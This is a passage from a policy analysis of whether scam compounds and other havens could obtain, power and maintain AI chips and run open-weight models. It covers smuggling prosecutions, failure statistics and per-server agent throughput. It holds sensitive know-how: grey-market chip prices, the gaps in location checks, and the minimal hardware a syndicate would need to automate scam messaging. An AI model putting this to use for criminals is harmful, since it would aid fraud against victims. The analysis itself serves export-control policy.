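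Even Epoch AI's lowest figure is about fifty times what Shwe Kokko could have powered. The trade is therefore large enough to supply a haven, but China is an unusually good market for smuggled chips. Reselling them there is legal, according to Epoch AI, and American reporters found 70 to 100 dealers in 2024. Some handled dozens of chips a month, while others took orders for 200 or 300 at a time.

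Russia, which is also under sanctions, obtained nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million in six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Grunewald and Fist. That would be more than Shwe Kokko's connection could support, but Russia has banks, ports and a large import trade that no militia can match.

### Cases in court

The largest prosecution involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and others with diverting servers to China. The alleged scheme covered about $2.5 billion of equipment, which Epoch AI estimates at 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China, though Epoch AI reads other passages of the indictment as meaning that at least half of the total did. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

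On 1 October 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, over more than $300 million of servers allegedly smuggled to China. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* mentions one order in which Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 H100 servers. With eight chips in each server, that is about $35,000 a chip, so $300 million would buy around 8,500 H100s.

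A smaller case, against a Texas company called Hao Global, ended in a plea deal. Epoch AI's database lists 1,776 H100s in that case that prosecutors believe reached China. Other governments have begun prosecuting too. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

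Hao Global's chips alone would have needed about 2.5 MW and a hall larger than the 1,000-chip one. Prosecutors say the shipments in the Lui case took place in 2023 and 2024, so about two years passed before the arrest. By then, a syndicate could have been running its chips for a long time in a place where no American court can order their return.

### No documented delivery to a haven

No delivery of advanced accelerators to a scam compound or a breakaway region has been publicly documented. The closest evidence is a CBS News investigation, described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Most companies there have nothing to do with scams, so this shows only that some dealers already do business in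 the same region as the compounds.

The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that no chips have arrived. The published estimates are about China and would not cover a few servers in Myawaddy. Eight or sixteen accelerators would also use little more power than a few air-conditioned offices. Thousands of chips would be harder to miss, because they would need far more power and cooling, and journalists and activists have been studying satellite images of these compounds for years.

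### The million chips nobody can place

Koopmanschap and Barten used data from Epoch AI to estimate how many accelerators are unaccounted for. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips made to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

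The 20.2 million figure may be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI separately estimates that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world's total. This makes little difference here, because Epoch AI's count of physical chips is also around 20 million.

The million is an upper bound, and the real number of hidden chips could be far lower. A chip without a known owner is usually one that researchers haven't matched to a buyer, since universities, hospitals, banks and small cloud companies all buy accelerators without announcing it. Even if some of the chips are hidden, they could be spread across thousands of places, and a cluster approaching a million chips would need nearly all of them in one. A million H100s would also draw about 1,400 MW, more than the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws. No haven could come close to powering that, so the upper bound is of little use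 in estimating how much computing havens could host.

It may not even be a strict ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, not location, and leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China, so a smuggled chip may still be listed under the company that first bought it. Bloomberg reported, for example, that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's check of the company's sites found about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so have an owner on paper, and Megaspeed may have an innocent explanation for the gap. But if Epoch AI is right that about 660,000 H100-equivalents went to China, many of the untraced chips are probably there and unavailable to anyone else.

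The figures are also going out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter doubles every nine months. The number of chips unaccounted for will grow with it unless tracing improves.

### Who would sell to a haven

A syndicate would compete for chips with some of the richest companies in the world. CNAS says five American companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital equipment in 2026, mostly for AI. These companies sign long contracts with the manufacturers, who have no reason to deal with an unknown buyer. The shortage has also kept older chips valuable. CNAS reports that renting an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, and that Meta is keeping some old data centers running longer because it can't get enough new servers.

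That leaves the grey market, where dealers sell genuine chips through channels that the maker or export law doesn't permit. Grunewald and Fist report one order of 2,400 H100s, with their servers, for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, compared with the $35,000 that Lui allegedly paid a manufacturer. For newer chips, Epoch AI says grey-market buyers can pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A dealer might charge a militia still more, because it would be under sanctions and the delivery could go wrong. But an order for a few hundred chips would be ordinary for this market, and a dealer who already breaks export law may not care much who the buyer is.

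A grey-market buyer also can't count on a warranty or help from the manufacturer. A company in China with a dead server can find another dealer or an independent repairer, but in Myawaddy the simplest solution would be to buy more servers than necessary and take parts from the broken ones. Keeping a tenth of the machines as spares would add about a tenth to the cost of the hardware.

Consumer graphics cards are much easier to get. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale for $1,599 in 2022, has about a third of an H100's peak arithmetic speed, so three of them match it on paper for less than $5,000. Shops around the world sell such cards, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis of chip tracking. Each RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so, like the cards in old ether mines, it is a poor choice for training a large model, but it can run smaller ones.

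A haven could also try to buy Chinese accelerators, which American officials have less power to control. Huawei's chips were about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Chinese companies want more Huawei chips than Huawei can make, so a militia would again be competing with richer customers.

### Location checks and chip-tracking law

American law mostly controls the sale of chips and does much less to control where they go afterwards. Exporters must get any required licence, but they commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully. Grunewald and Fist argue that this encourages companies to know as little as possible about their final customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the rules, had an enforcement budget of about $55 million in 2024. One of its officers covered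 all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

Grunewald and Fist proposed that exporters should have to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States, moves on to another country or changes owner. They also recommended location verification, in which a chip's owner proves to the authorities that the chip is not in China. One method is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message from a computer at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near that computer.

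The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks for controlled chips. As of May 2026, it had not become law, and CNAS was still recommending that the government adopt such checks. Until this bill or a similar one becomes law, nobody has to report that an H100 sold in Singapore has been moved to Myanmar.

Even a compulsory location check might do little about havens. It is meant to detect chips in China, and a method accurate to within a few hundred kilometres could show that a chip was not in Beijing without showing whether it was in Thailand or just across the river in Myawaddy. A chip that stopped responding would still raise suspicion, and the manufacturer could refuse to sell its owner more chips.

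### How many chips a syndicate could afford

The hardware price depends on the chip generation. H100s cost about $50,000 each on the grey market, including the server. The Supermicro figures imply about $18,000 per H100-equivalent for newer chips at the manufacturer's price, or roughly $30,000 after a typical grey-market markup. None of these prices includes the building, generators, cooling or the network between servers.

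Published revenues for individual compounds are rare. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported in 2024 that digital wallets linked to one company at KK Park had received about $100 million in less than two years. The United States Institute of Peace estimated the same year that syndicates in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos were together stealing about $43.8 billion a year. The richest syndicates may have far more money than a typical compound. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, with running scam compounds, and moved to seize bitcoin worth about $15 billion.

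| Hardware budget | What the sum represents | H100s at $50,000 | H100-equivalents in newer chips at $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | A tenth of the KK Park company's receipts | 200 | 330 |
| $100 million | All of those receipts | 2,000 | 3,300 |
| $1 billion | About 2% of a year's scam income in the three countries | 20,000 | 33,000 |
| $15 billion | The bitcoin in the Prince Group case | 300,000 | 500,000 |

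The first row is the most realistic for a single company, because wages, rent, bribes and the owners' profits must also come out of its receipts. Filling Shwe Kokko's 8 MW connection with H100s would cost about $280 million, nearly three times the KK Park company's total known receipts. A large syndicate could afford that, but it could not easily power the 300,000 H100s that the sum in the last row would buy, which would need about 420 MW.

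A syndicate would also compare the chips with other ways of making money. If it spent $280 million on accelerators, it couldn't spend that money on new compounds, and the chips would lose value as better ones appeared. Buying a single eight-chip server would be a much easier decision. It would cost $400,000 at the grey-market price, and the KK Park company received that much about every three days on average.

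## Hardware failures and the staff needed to repair them

Most syndicates could afford a server with eight accelerators, but they would need someone to keep it running. Accelerators break down far more often than ordinary servers. The harm from a breakdown depends mainly on whether the chips are training a model or running one.

### What breaks, and why one fault can stop everything

The best-known record of such faults comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1% of the stops to faults in the chips and the direct links between them, and 17.2% to faults in the chips' fast memory.

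The mix of failure causes varies from site to site. In a later Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators, memory had become the largest cause, at 22.9% of interruptions (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). But on an American university system with mostly older chips, memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the chip (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*).

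The cables between servers fail too. Many are optical, and the plug at each end, called a transceiver, converts electrical signals to light and back. The Chinese company Alibaba attributes 15.8% of its training failures to the network, including 6.7% to optics, according to *SHIFT* (2025). Power supplies are a smaller worry because servers usually have more of them than they need.

One fault can stop a training job because the chips work in step. Each chip calculates part of an adjustment to the model, and all of them combine their results before the next step begins. If one chip fails, the others can't finish the step, so the program halts and someone has to restart it. If one chip slows down, all the others wait. With inference, a broken server takes one copy of the model offline while the other copies keep answering questions. In *Resilient AI*, a presentation on Meta's systems, Rabinovitsj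 similarly contrasts ordinary data centers, where millions of separate jobs degrade gradually, with a training cluster, where a single job fails suddenly.

### How often a cluster would stop

A GPU-day is one accelerator, often called a GPU (graphics processing unit), running for one day. Meta's 16,384 chips ran for about 885,000 GPU-days, and the job stopped about once every 2,100 GPU-days. At that rate, a job running on 64 accelerators would stop about once a month. A job running on 5,700, about as many as Shwe Kokko's old 8 MW connection could have powered, would stop about every nine hours.

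Some newer records are better than Meta's and others are worse. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days among 504 B200s in South Korea, or one per 1,600 GPU-days. Meta's later job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or one per 3,500 GPU-days if each server held eight chips. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), the K2 model's developers had hardware trouble almost every week with 480 older A100s, or roughly one problem per 3,400 GPU-days.

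The worst failure rates are about six times Llama 3's. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta job on 1,024 chips that failed every 7.9 hours on average, or once per 340 GPU-days. Training of Meta's earlier OPT model was interrupted over 40 times in two weeks on 992 chips, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), which works out to one interruption per slightly under 350 GPU-days. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a single cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold.

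| Accelerators in one job | Time between stops at Llama 3's rate | At 350 GPU-days per stop |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 months | 6 weeks |
| 64 | 1 month | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 8 hours |
| 5,700 | 9 hours | 90 minutes |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |

The table assumes that stops increase in proportion to the number of chips, which is only approximately true. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, while scaling up the rate from Meta's 32,000-chip job would give one every 50 minutes. Some of the studies also include software faults, and others include only hardware faults.

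All of these clusters had professional operators and reliable electricity, so a haven could do worse than the right-hand column. Even with both, a new site would probably have more faulty hardware at first. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes language models trained on a brand-new cluster, notes that new machines are more likely to include faulty GPUs.

### Heat, dust and unstable power

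Hot server rooms can cause memory errors and errors in the links between chips, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*. Chips also slow themselves down when they get hot. Meta noticed that higher midday temperatures made Llama 3's training speed vary by 1 to 2% over the day, even in a purpose-built data center. The effect would be larger in a converted building in Myawaddy unless the cooling was very good.

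Dust gets into optical plugs and blocks some of the light, so the link drops and comes back, which engineers call flapping. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) describes a newer design that builds the optics in next to the chips. Meta found that these links ran about five times as long between failures, but technicians can't replace the optics when they fail.

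Training also strains the power supply, because thousands of chips cut their power use at the same moment when they pause to exchange results or save their work. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. A cluster of 5,700 H100s might swing by a few megawatts, a large share of an 8 MW generator plant's output, so the operator would probably need batteries to keep the voltage steady.

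The university system that Cui and colleagues studied had eight system-wide outages in two and a half years, and only one was caused by unstable power, after a tornado. A site on generators would have many more power-related outages. One power failure a day at the 5,700-chip site would raise the number of stops from about 2.7 to 3.7 a day. None of the studies measured accelerators in a hot, dusty building with unreliable power, so any estimate of the combined effect is a guess.

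### Saved states and spare machines

Training programs regularly save a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one after a fault. The operator loses the work done since that checkpoint and the time needed to replace the faulty machine and reload. Meta kept Llama 3 training productively more than 90% of the time despite 419 unexpected stops and 47 planned ones, so it must have lost less than 17 minutes per stop on average.

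Smaller teams are much slower to recover from failures. On the South Korean cluster, just reloading the checkpoint took 33 minutes on average. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when a person had to. Some manual recoveries took up to 53 hours because the fault happened at night or on a weekend.

The speed of recovery can therefore matter more than the number of faults. A 5,700-chip cluster that stopped every nine hours would lose about 3% of its time at Meta's recovery speed. If each recovery took 3.3 hours, it would lose 27%, and the 103-day run that could repeat GPT-4's training on 8 MW would take about 140 days. With the same slow recovery and the worst recorded failure rate, the cluster would train less than a third of the time.

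Operators keep spare servers ready so they don't have to wait for repairs. The K2 team had four spares for 60 working servers, and the South Korean cluster had three for 60, though operators often tied those up by assigning slow machines to other tasks. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5 to 20% extra capacity, based on servers that were available 99.5% of the time.

A haven would need more spares if replacement parts took a long time to arrive. At Llama 3's rate, a 5,700-chip cluster would have about two hardware faults a day. If each took a server out of service for five days, about ten of its roughly 710 servers would be waiting for repair at any time. If parts from the grey market took a month, about 60 would be waiting, or 9%. This is probably an overestimate, since rebooting the server fixes many faults.

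### Servers that nobody touched for two years

Some computers have run for years without any repairs. Microsoft's sealed capsule off Orkney held 864 servers, and eight failed in two years, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. Microsoft put the failure rate at one-eighth of what it saw on land. Its researchers thought the main reasons were the dry nitrogen in the capsule, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people bumping into things. The team took failed servers offline instead of repairing them. One researcher said the capsule had also run well on what would count as "an unreliable grid" for most data centers on land.

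This is good evidence that ordinary servers can work unattended, but Teague and colleagues note that the capsule contained no GPUs. Eight failures among 864 servers in two years is about one per 79,000 server-days. Llama 3's training had a hardware-related interruption about every 340 server-days, more than 200 times as often. This comparison exaggerates the difference in reliability, because many of Meta's servers worked again after a restart, while Microsoft's eight failed servers stayed off.

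Teague and colleagues still think the need to repair the links by hand would be the main obstacle to training on the seabed. Nitrogen may protect the chips from corrosion, but they don't expect it to reduce optical failures.

More recent evidence suggests that link repairs are less urgent than that. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. It spreads each transfer over many paths and stops using a path when data goes missing. Operators can largely ignore failed links between switches and repair them when they have time. When a faulty transceiver disconnected several servers during a job on 50,000 GPUs, the job slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered.

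A job can still stop if the transceiver in a server's own network card fails completely. The system also needs recent network cards, which a buyer of second-hand H100 servers probably wouldn't have. But Salpekar and colleagues attribute only 5.3% of interruptions to switches and cables, so even without this system, most interruptions would come from other parts.

The seabed problem mostly disappears on land, where technicians can reach the machines. A remote site might even copy Microsoft and keep people out, since Araujo and colleagues mention that a technician repairing one link often disturbs its neighbours. A shipping container with 12 GPU servers running separate copies of a model would have about 13 hardware faults a year at Llama 3's rate. The operator could restart those servers remotely and leave any that didn't recover switched off until the next visit.

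### How many people, and which skills

A 5,700-chip cluster would have fewer than three stops a day at Llama 3's rate. If each needed two hours of a technician's time, repairs would take less than one person's working day. But faults also happen at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes four or five employees, and keeping two takes about ten. The site would also need electricians, generator mechanics and someone to maintain the cooling. As a rough guide, a large bitcoin mine employs a few dozen people and a large cloud data center perhaps 50 to 150.

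Cryptocurrency mine workers replace fans, power supplies and whole machines, and they know how to run a large electrical load. Their machines work independently, so a worker can unplug one without affecting the others. This experience prepares them well to maintain inference servers, but not to find the one chip among thousands that is delaying a training job.

Finding a faulty chip can be difficult. In Meta's later job, 37 interruptions came from chips that produced wrong numbers, often without reporting an error. Engineers traced them to seven servers, in investigations that took several hours to several days. The South Korean cluster had a storage problem that appeared only when about 60 servers worked together. Five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier, had to combine their data to diagnose it. Only 13 of the 104 training sessions that people started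 by hand on that cluster reached the training stage.

Good software can replace much of this work, but experienced engineers have to build it. According to a summary posted by HKU SPACE, a college in Hong Kong, Meta's team had to restart the OPT training by hand 35 times in two months. When it trained Llama 3 on sixteen times as many chips, Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days.

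These engineers don't have to live at the site. The K2 team trained its model on a cluster that Nvidia hosted and maintained, so different organisations ran the training and repaired the hardware. A syndicate could split the work the same way, with technicians in the compound and a few specialists abroad working over the internet. But it could not call on Nvidia's engineers, so its technicians would often have to guess at things those engineers would know.

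Money would not be the main obstacle to hiring. Ten technicians paid $60,000 each would cost $600,000 a year, while the accelerators for an 8 MW site would cost about $280 million on the grey market. Compounds already employ people to maintain hundreds of computers and the generators that power them. They have also lured educated workers with fake advertisements for technology jobs, so some of the people held there may have useful skills.

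But forced labour is a poor way to staff a training cluster. A resentful technician could loosen a plug, and the fault would look like any other failing link. Skilled volunteers would have to accept living under a militia and risking a raid or prosecution at home, even though they could do similar work at ordinary data centers in Malaysia or Thailand. A syndicate could probably persuade a few technicians to look after inference servers, but engineers who can keep thousands of chips training together are much scarcer, and the largest AI companies are competing to hire them.

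## The smallest installation that can run a capable model

A few technicians can look after a handful of inference servers, so a haven that could never train a large model might still run one. The minimum number of servers depends mainly on memory. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its parameters (also called weights) to calculate each one. The weights are kept in the accelerators' fast memory because fetching them from a disk for every token would make the model too slow to be useful.

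### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers often store parameters as 16-bit numbers, or two bytes each, so a model with a trillion parameters takes 2,000 gigabytes (GB), which would fill the memory of 25 H100s. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits halves the total, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again, to 500 GB. The actual 4-bit file is a little larger because some parameters stay at higher precision, so 525 GB is a reasonable estimate.

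A server with eight H100s needs about 11 kW with cooling and has 640 GB of fast memory, which is barely enough to hold the model. The server also needs working memory for each conversation, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read instead of recalculating them. These results take about 70 kilobytes a token in DeepSeek-V3, which stores them compactly, and over 300 in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

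If the software needs a tenth of the server's memory for its own calculations, about 50 GB remains for conversations. With the compact design, that holds about 700,000 tokens, enough for 70 conversations of 10,000 tokens each or seven of 100,000. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a novel, but an agent that works on a program for hours can easily reach that length.

Even this may be optimistic. Hyperstack, which rents out AI servers, downloaded Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters stored mostly at 4 bits, and measured 1,561 GB. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, it would be 1,400 GB. If a trillion-parameter model exceeded its calculated size by the same proportion, it would take nearly 560 GB and leave less than 20 GB for conversations, so an operator with H100s would probably want two servers. Eight H200s, a later version of the H100 with 141 GB each, would hold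 the model comfortably.

### What the memory savings cost

Rounding the parameters loses some information. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its developers' guide, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, covers a model with 675 billion parameters. The 8-bit version needs eight H200s, while the 4-bit version runs on four B200s. The guide recommends the 8-bit version for conversations longer than 64,000 tokens, where the 4-bit version does worse, and says the 4-bit version will probably do slightly worse on images too. Red Hat describes the quality of the 4-bit version it publishes as "near-baseline".

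On H100s, the 4-bit version would save memory but run at about the same speed as the 8-bit one, because the H100 can't do arithmetic directly in 4-bit numbers. The B200 can, so it runs the 4-bit version much faster than the 8-bit one.

Some developers prepare a model for rounding while they train it. The cloud company Lambda says Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, did this for the model's 4-bit weights. The scores Moonshot published should therefore already include most of the loss from rounding.

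Most large open-weight models also save computing by using only some of their parameters for each token. This design, called mixture of experts, divides many of the model's parameters into groups and uses a few groups for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 groups, so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token. According to Thunder Compute, another rental company, speed depends on the number of active parameters, but memory requirements depend on the total. All the groups have to stay loaded because the next token may need different ones.

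The main drawback is that the groups are on different chips, which must exchange data for every token. Links inside a server are fast enough, but links between servers need special network equipment, and an ordinary internet connection between distant sites would slow the model badly. Scattered containers would therefore each need a complete copy of the model.

### The strongest open-weight models in December 2026

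*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. The best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, and Amazon released Ergo's on 1 December.

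K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3. Spheron, which also rents out servers, says the file is the same size and that the model ran on a single server with eight B300s, a newer Nvidia chip. Such a server has about 2,300 GB of fast memory and needs roughly 17 kW with cooling. Running the model on H100s would take at least 20 chips, which in practice means at least three servers. Hyperstack says the official guides for K3 support nothing older than the B200's generation.

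The published minimum for running Kimi K3 is far below the 64 or more accelerators that its developer, Moonshot, recommends. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists eight GB300s (the B300 sold together with an Nvidia processor) or eight comparable AMD chips, but advises using several servers for real traffic. Spheron dismisses Moonshot's recommendation as boilerplate, though it has a commercial interest in customers believing that renting one server is enough.

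vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports a speed of 118 tokens a second for each user on 16 GB300s. It rises to 370 with a technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. People read at about five or six tokens a second, so either speed is much faster than a person could follow.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is close to the worked example because it has a trillion parameters. On 6 October, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the weights were due on the 27th. On 29 October, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they had been released, and Mistral has confirmed this in an announcement.

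Mistral called it the best open-weight model for coding, with 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line. K3.1 Pro overtook it about a week later with 65.7%, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. The two sets of scores are not fully comparable, since one DeepSeek model has 31% in Mistral's chart and 42.3% in ITHome's table, but that discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between the leaders.

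| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware known to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | Eight B300s |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550–610 GB (calculated) | Not established |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500–560 GB (calculated) | Not established |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500–560 GB (calculated) | Eight B200s |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 60–75 GB | One B200, with shorter conversations |

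### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so the gap looks larger in points than in months.

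The lag in later comparisons varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, and about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Raschka counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score, so his figure for K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days when the weights came out to 93 on 3 December. He adds that the closed models' developers may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

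The scores ITHome published are similarly uneven. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, but it got 39.4% on a set of very hard exam questions where GPT-6 Astra got 65.8%. In a ranking of how well models did real users' tasks, K3.1 Pro was first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

What a model can do may matter more to a haven than how far it trails the frontier. Kimi K2.6, which runs on one server, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. The margins of error overlap widely, but someone with one server could have run a model roughly as capable as the one the leading laboratory was selling eight months earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. In October, Epoch AI found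 that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on unpatched versions, at about $1,000 per attack.

### The closed models may be much larger

These figures might understate what it takes to run the best AI. The companies behind the most capable closed models do not publish their sizes, and some of those models could be several times larger than a trillion parameters. For illustration, one guess in an online forum puts the weights of a leading closed model at about 5 terabytes (5,000 GB), though there is little evidence for that number.

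K3.1 Pro would take about 5.6 terabytes if stored at 16 bits. A model of that size would need about ten H100 servers, with 80 chips drawing 110 kW, or three B300 servers. The servers would need fast network links to act as one machine, and they would have less capacity than if they ran a smaller model. The equipment would still fit in a shipping container.

Size is therefore a weak reason to doubt that a haven could run such a model. A stronger one is that its developer has not released it, so a syndicate would need a stolen copy and would have to make it work without the developer's software or advice. Moving such a large file over a slow connection would also be a problem.

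### Workstations and gaming cards

Mistral Small 4, with 119 billion parameters, takes about 111 GB of memory at 8 bits, according to Thunder Compute, and 60 to 75 GB at 4 bits. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* recommends two B200s or H200s for the 8-bit version. The 4-bit version would fit on a workstation card such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB of memory and draws up to 600 watts, less than a hairdryer.

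OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of similar size from August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126.0 for the original GPT-4. Anyone with one good graphics card can therefore run a model well ahead of the best model of early 2023.

Gaming cards are more limited. The RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory can hold a model with about 30 billion parameters, such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, stored at 4 bits per parameter, plus a few short conversations. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer card matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier. That finding is more than a year old, and it depended on developers continuing to release strong small models.

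Some desktop computers can hold much larger models because their processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory. Apple sold its 2025 Mac Studio with up to 512 GB, and enthusiasts have run trillion-parameter models on two of them linked together, which draw less than 1 kW in total. The pair processes long documents slowly and can serve only one or two conversations at a time, so it would suit one person or one agent that can tolerate delays.

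### How many agents a server or a megawatt can run

A server uses its chips far more efficiently when it answers many conversations together than when it answers one at a time. The best measurement for a trillion-parameter model comes from Lambda, which ran Kimi K2.6 on a server with eight B200s. The server handled 32 simultaneous requests, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 tokens of requested output. It generated 1,408 tokens a second in total, or 44 for each request.

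By Nvidia's figures, eight B200s equal about 18 H100-equivalents, so the server generated about 78 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. The table below applies that rate to other installations. It counts an agent as one copy of the model generating 44 tokens a second without stopping. Real agents often wait for a web page to load or a program to finish, so the same hardware could serve more of them.

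The last two columns compare the output with human typing. Someone typing 40 words a minute without a break produces about 0.9 tokens a second. Strong models usually write out hidden reasoning before they answer, so the final column assumes they generate ten tokens for every one the reader sees.

| Installation | Power | Tokens written per second | Agents | Non-stop typists matched, no reasoning | With reasoning |
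|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 11 kW | 620 | 14 | 700 | 70 |
| Eight B200s (measured) | 16 kW | 1,408 | 32 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 140 kW | 7,800 | 175 | 8,600 | 860 |
| 1 MW of H100s | 1 MW | 54,000 | 1,200 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 MW of B200s | 1 MW | 88,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 9,800 |

The model barely fits on the hardware in the eight-H100 row. The numbers would be about a third as high for K3.1 Pro, because it has roughly three times as many active parameters as K2.6.

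A skilled operator might do several times better than the table's figures. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports 4,579 tokens a second per chip on racks of 72 linked chips, with each user getting 50 tokens a second. Counting the tokens the model reads in both cases, that is five times Lambda's rate per chip, with a larger model. But SemiAnalysis tested coding agents, which repeatedly send the same long text, so a server can reuse most of its earlier work. A haven would also probably not have such racks.

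The scam office that Petchkaew described at Yulong Bay Park had more than 500 workers. If all of them typed non-stop, they would produce about 450 tokens a second, which a single server with eight H100s could match. With reasoning, the model would need about 58 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 80 kW, less than half of the 175 kW that the office probably uses. For a compound with 5,000 workers, the AI would need about 0.8 MW, also less than half of what the offices would use.

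Typing speed is only a rough measure of how much work a server could replace. Workers also spend much of their day reading, waiting for replies, talking on the phone and moving money, so a server that matched their typing would not do all of their jobs. But a server can run 24 hours a day, and a model that needs to write only when a victim replies can handle many more conversations than a person can. Either way, a compound that wanted AI to write its messages would need far less hardware than its old power connection could have supported.

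### Fine-tuning an existing model

Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on new examples, such as text in a particular language or records of a particular job. It takes little computation. A common rule is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Kimi K2.6 has about 32 billion active parameters, so training it on a billion tokens, the equivalent of about 7,500 books, would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that in 17 hours at the working rate, or in about a week at a tenth of that rate.

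Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, the previous version, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 30,000 times as much. The developer has already paid for that computing, and anyone who downloads the weights benefits from it.

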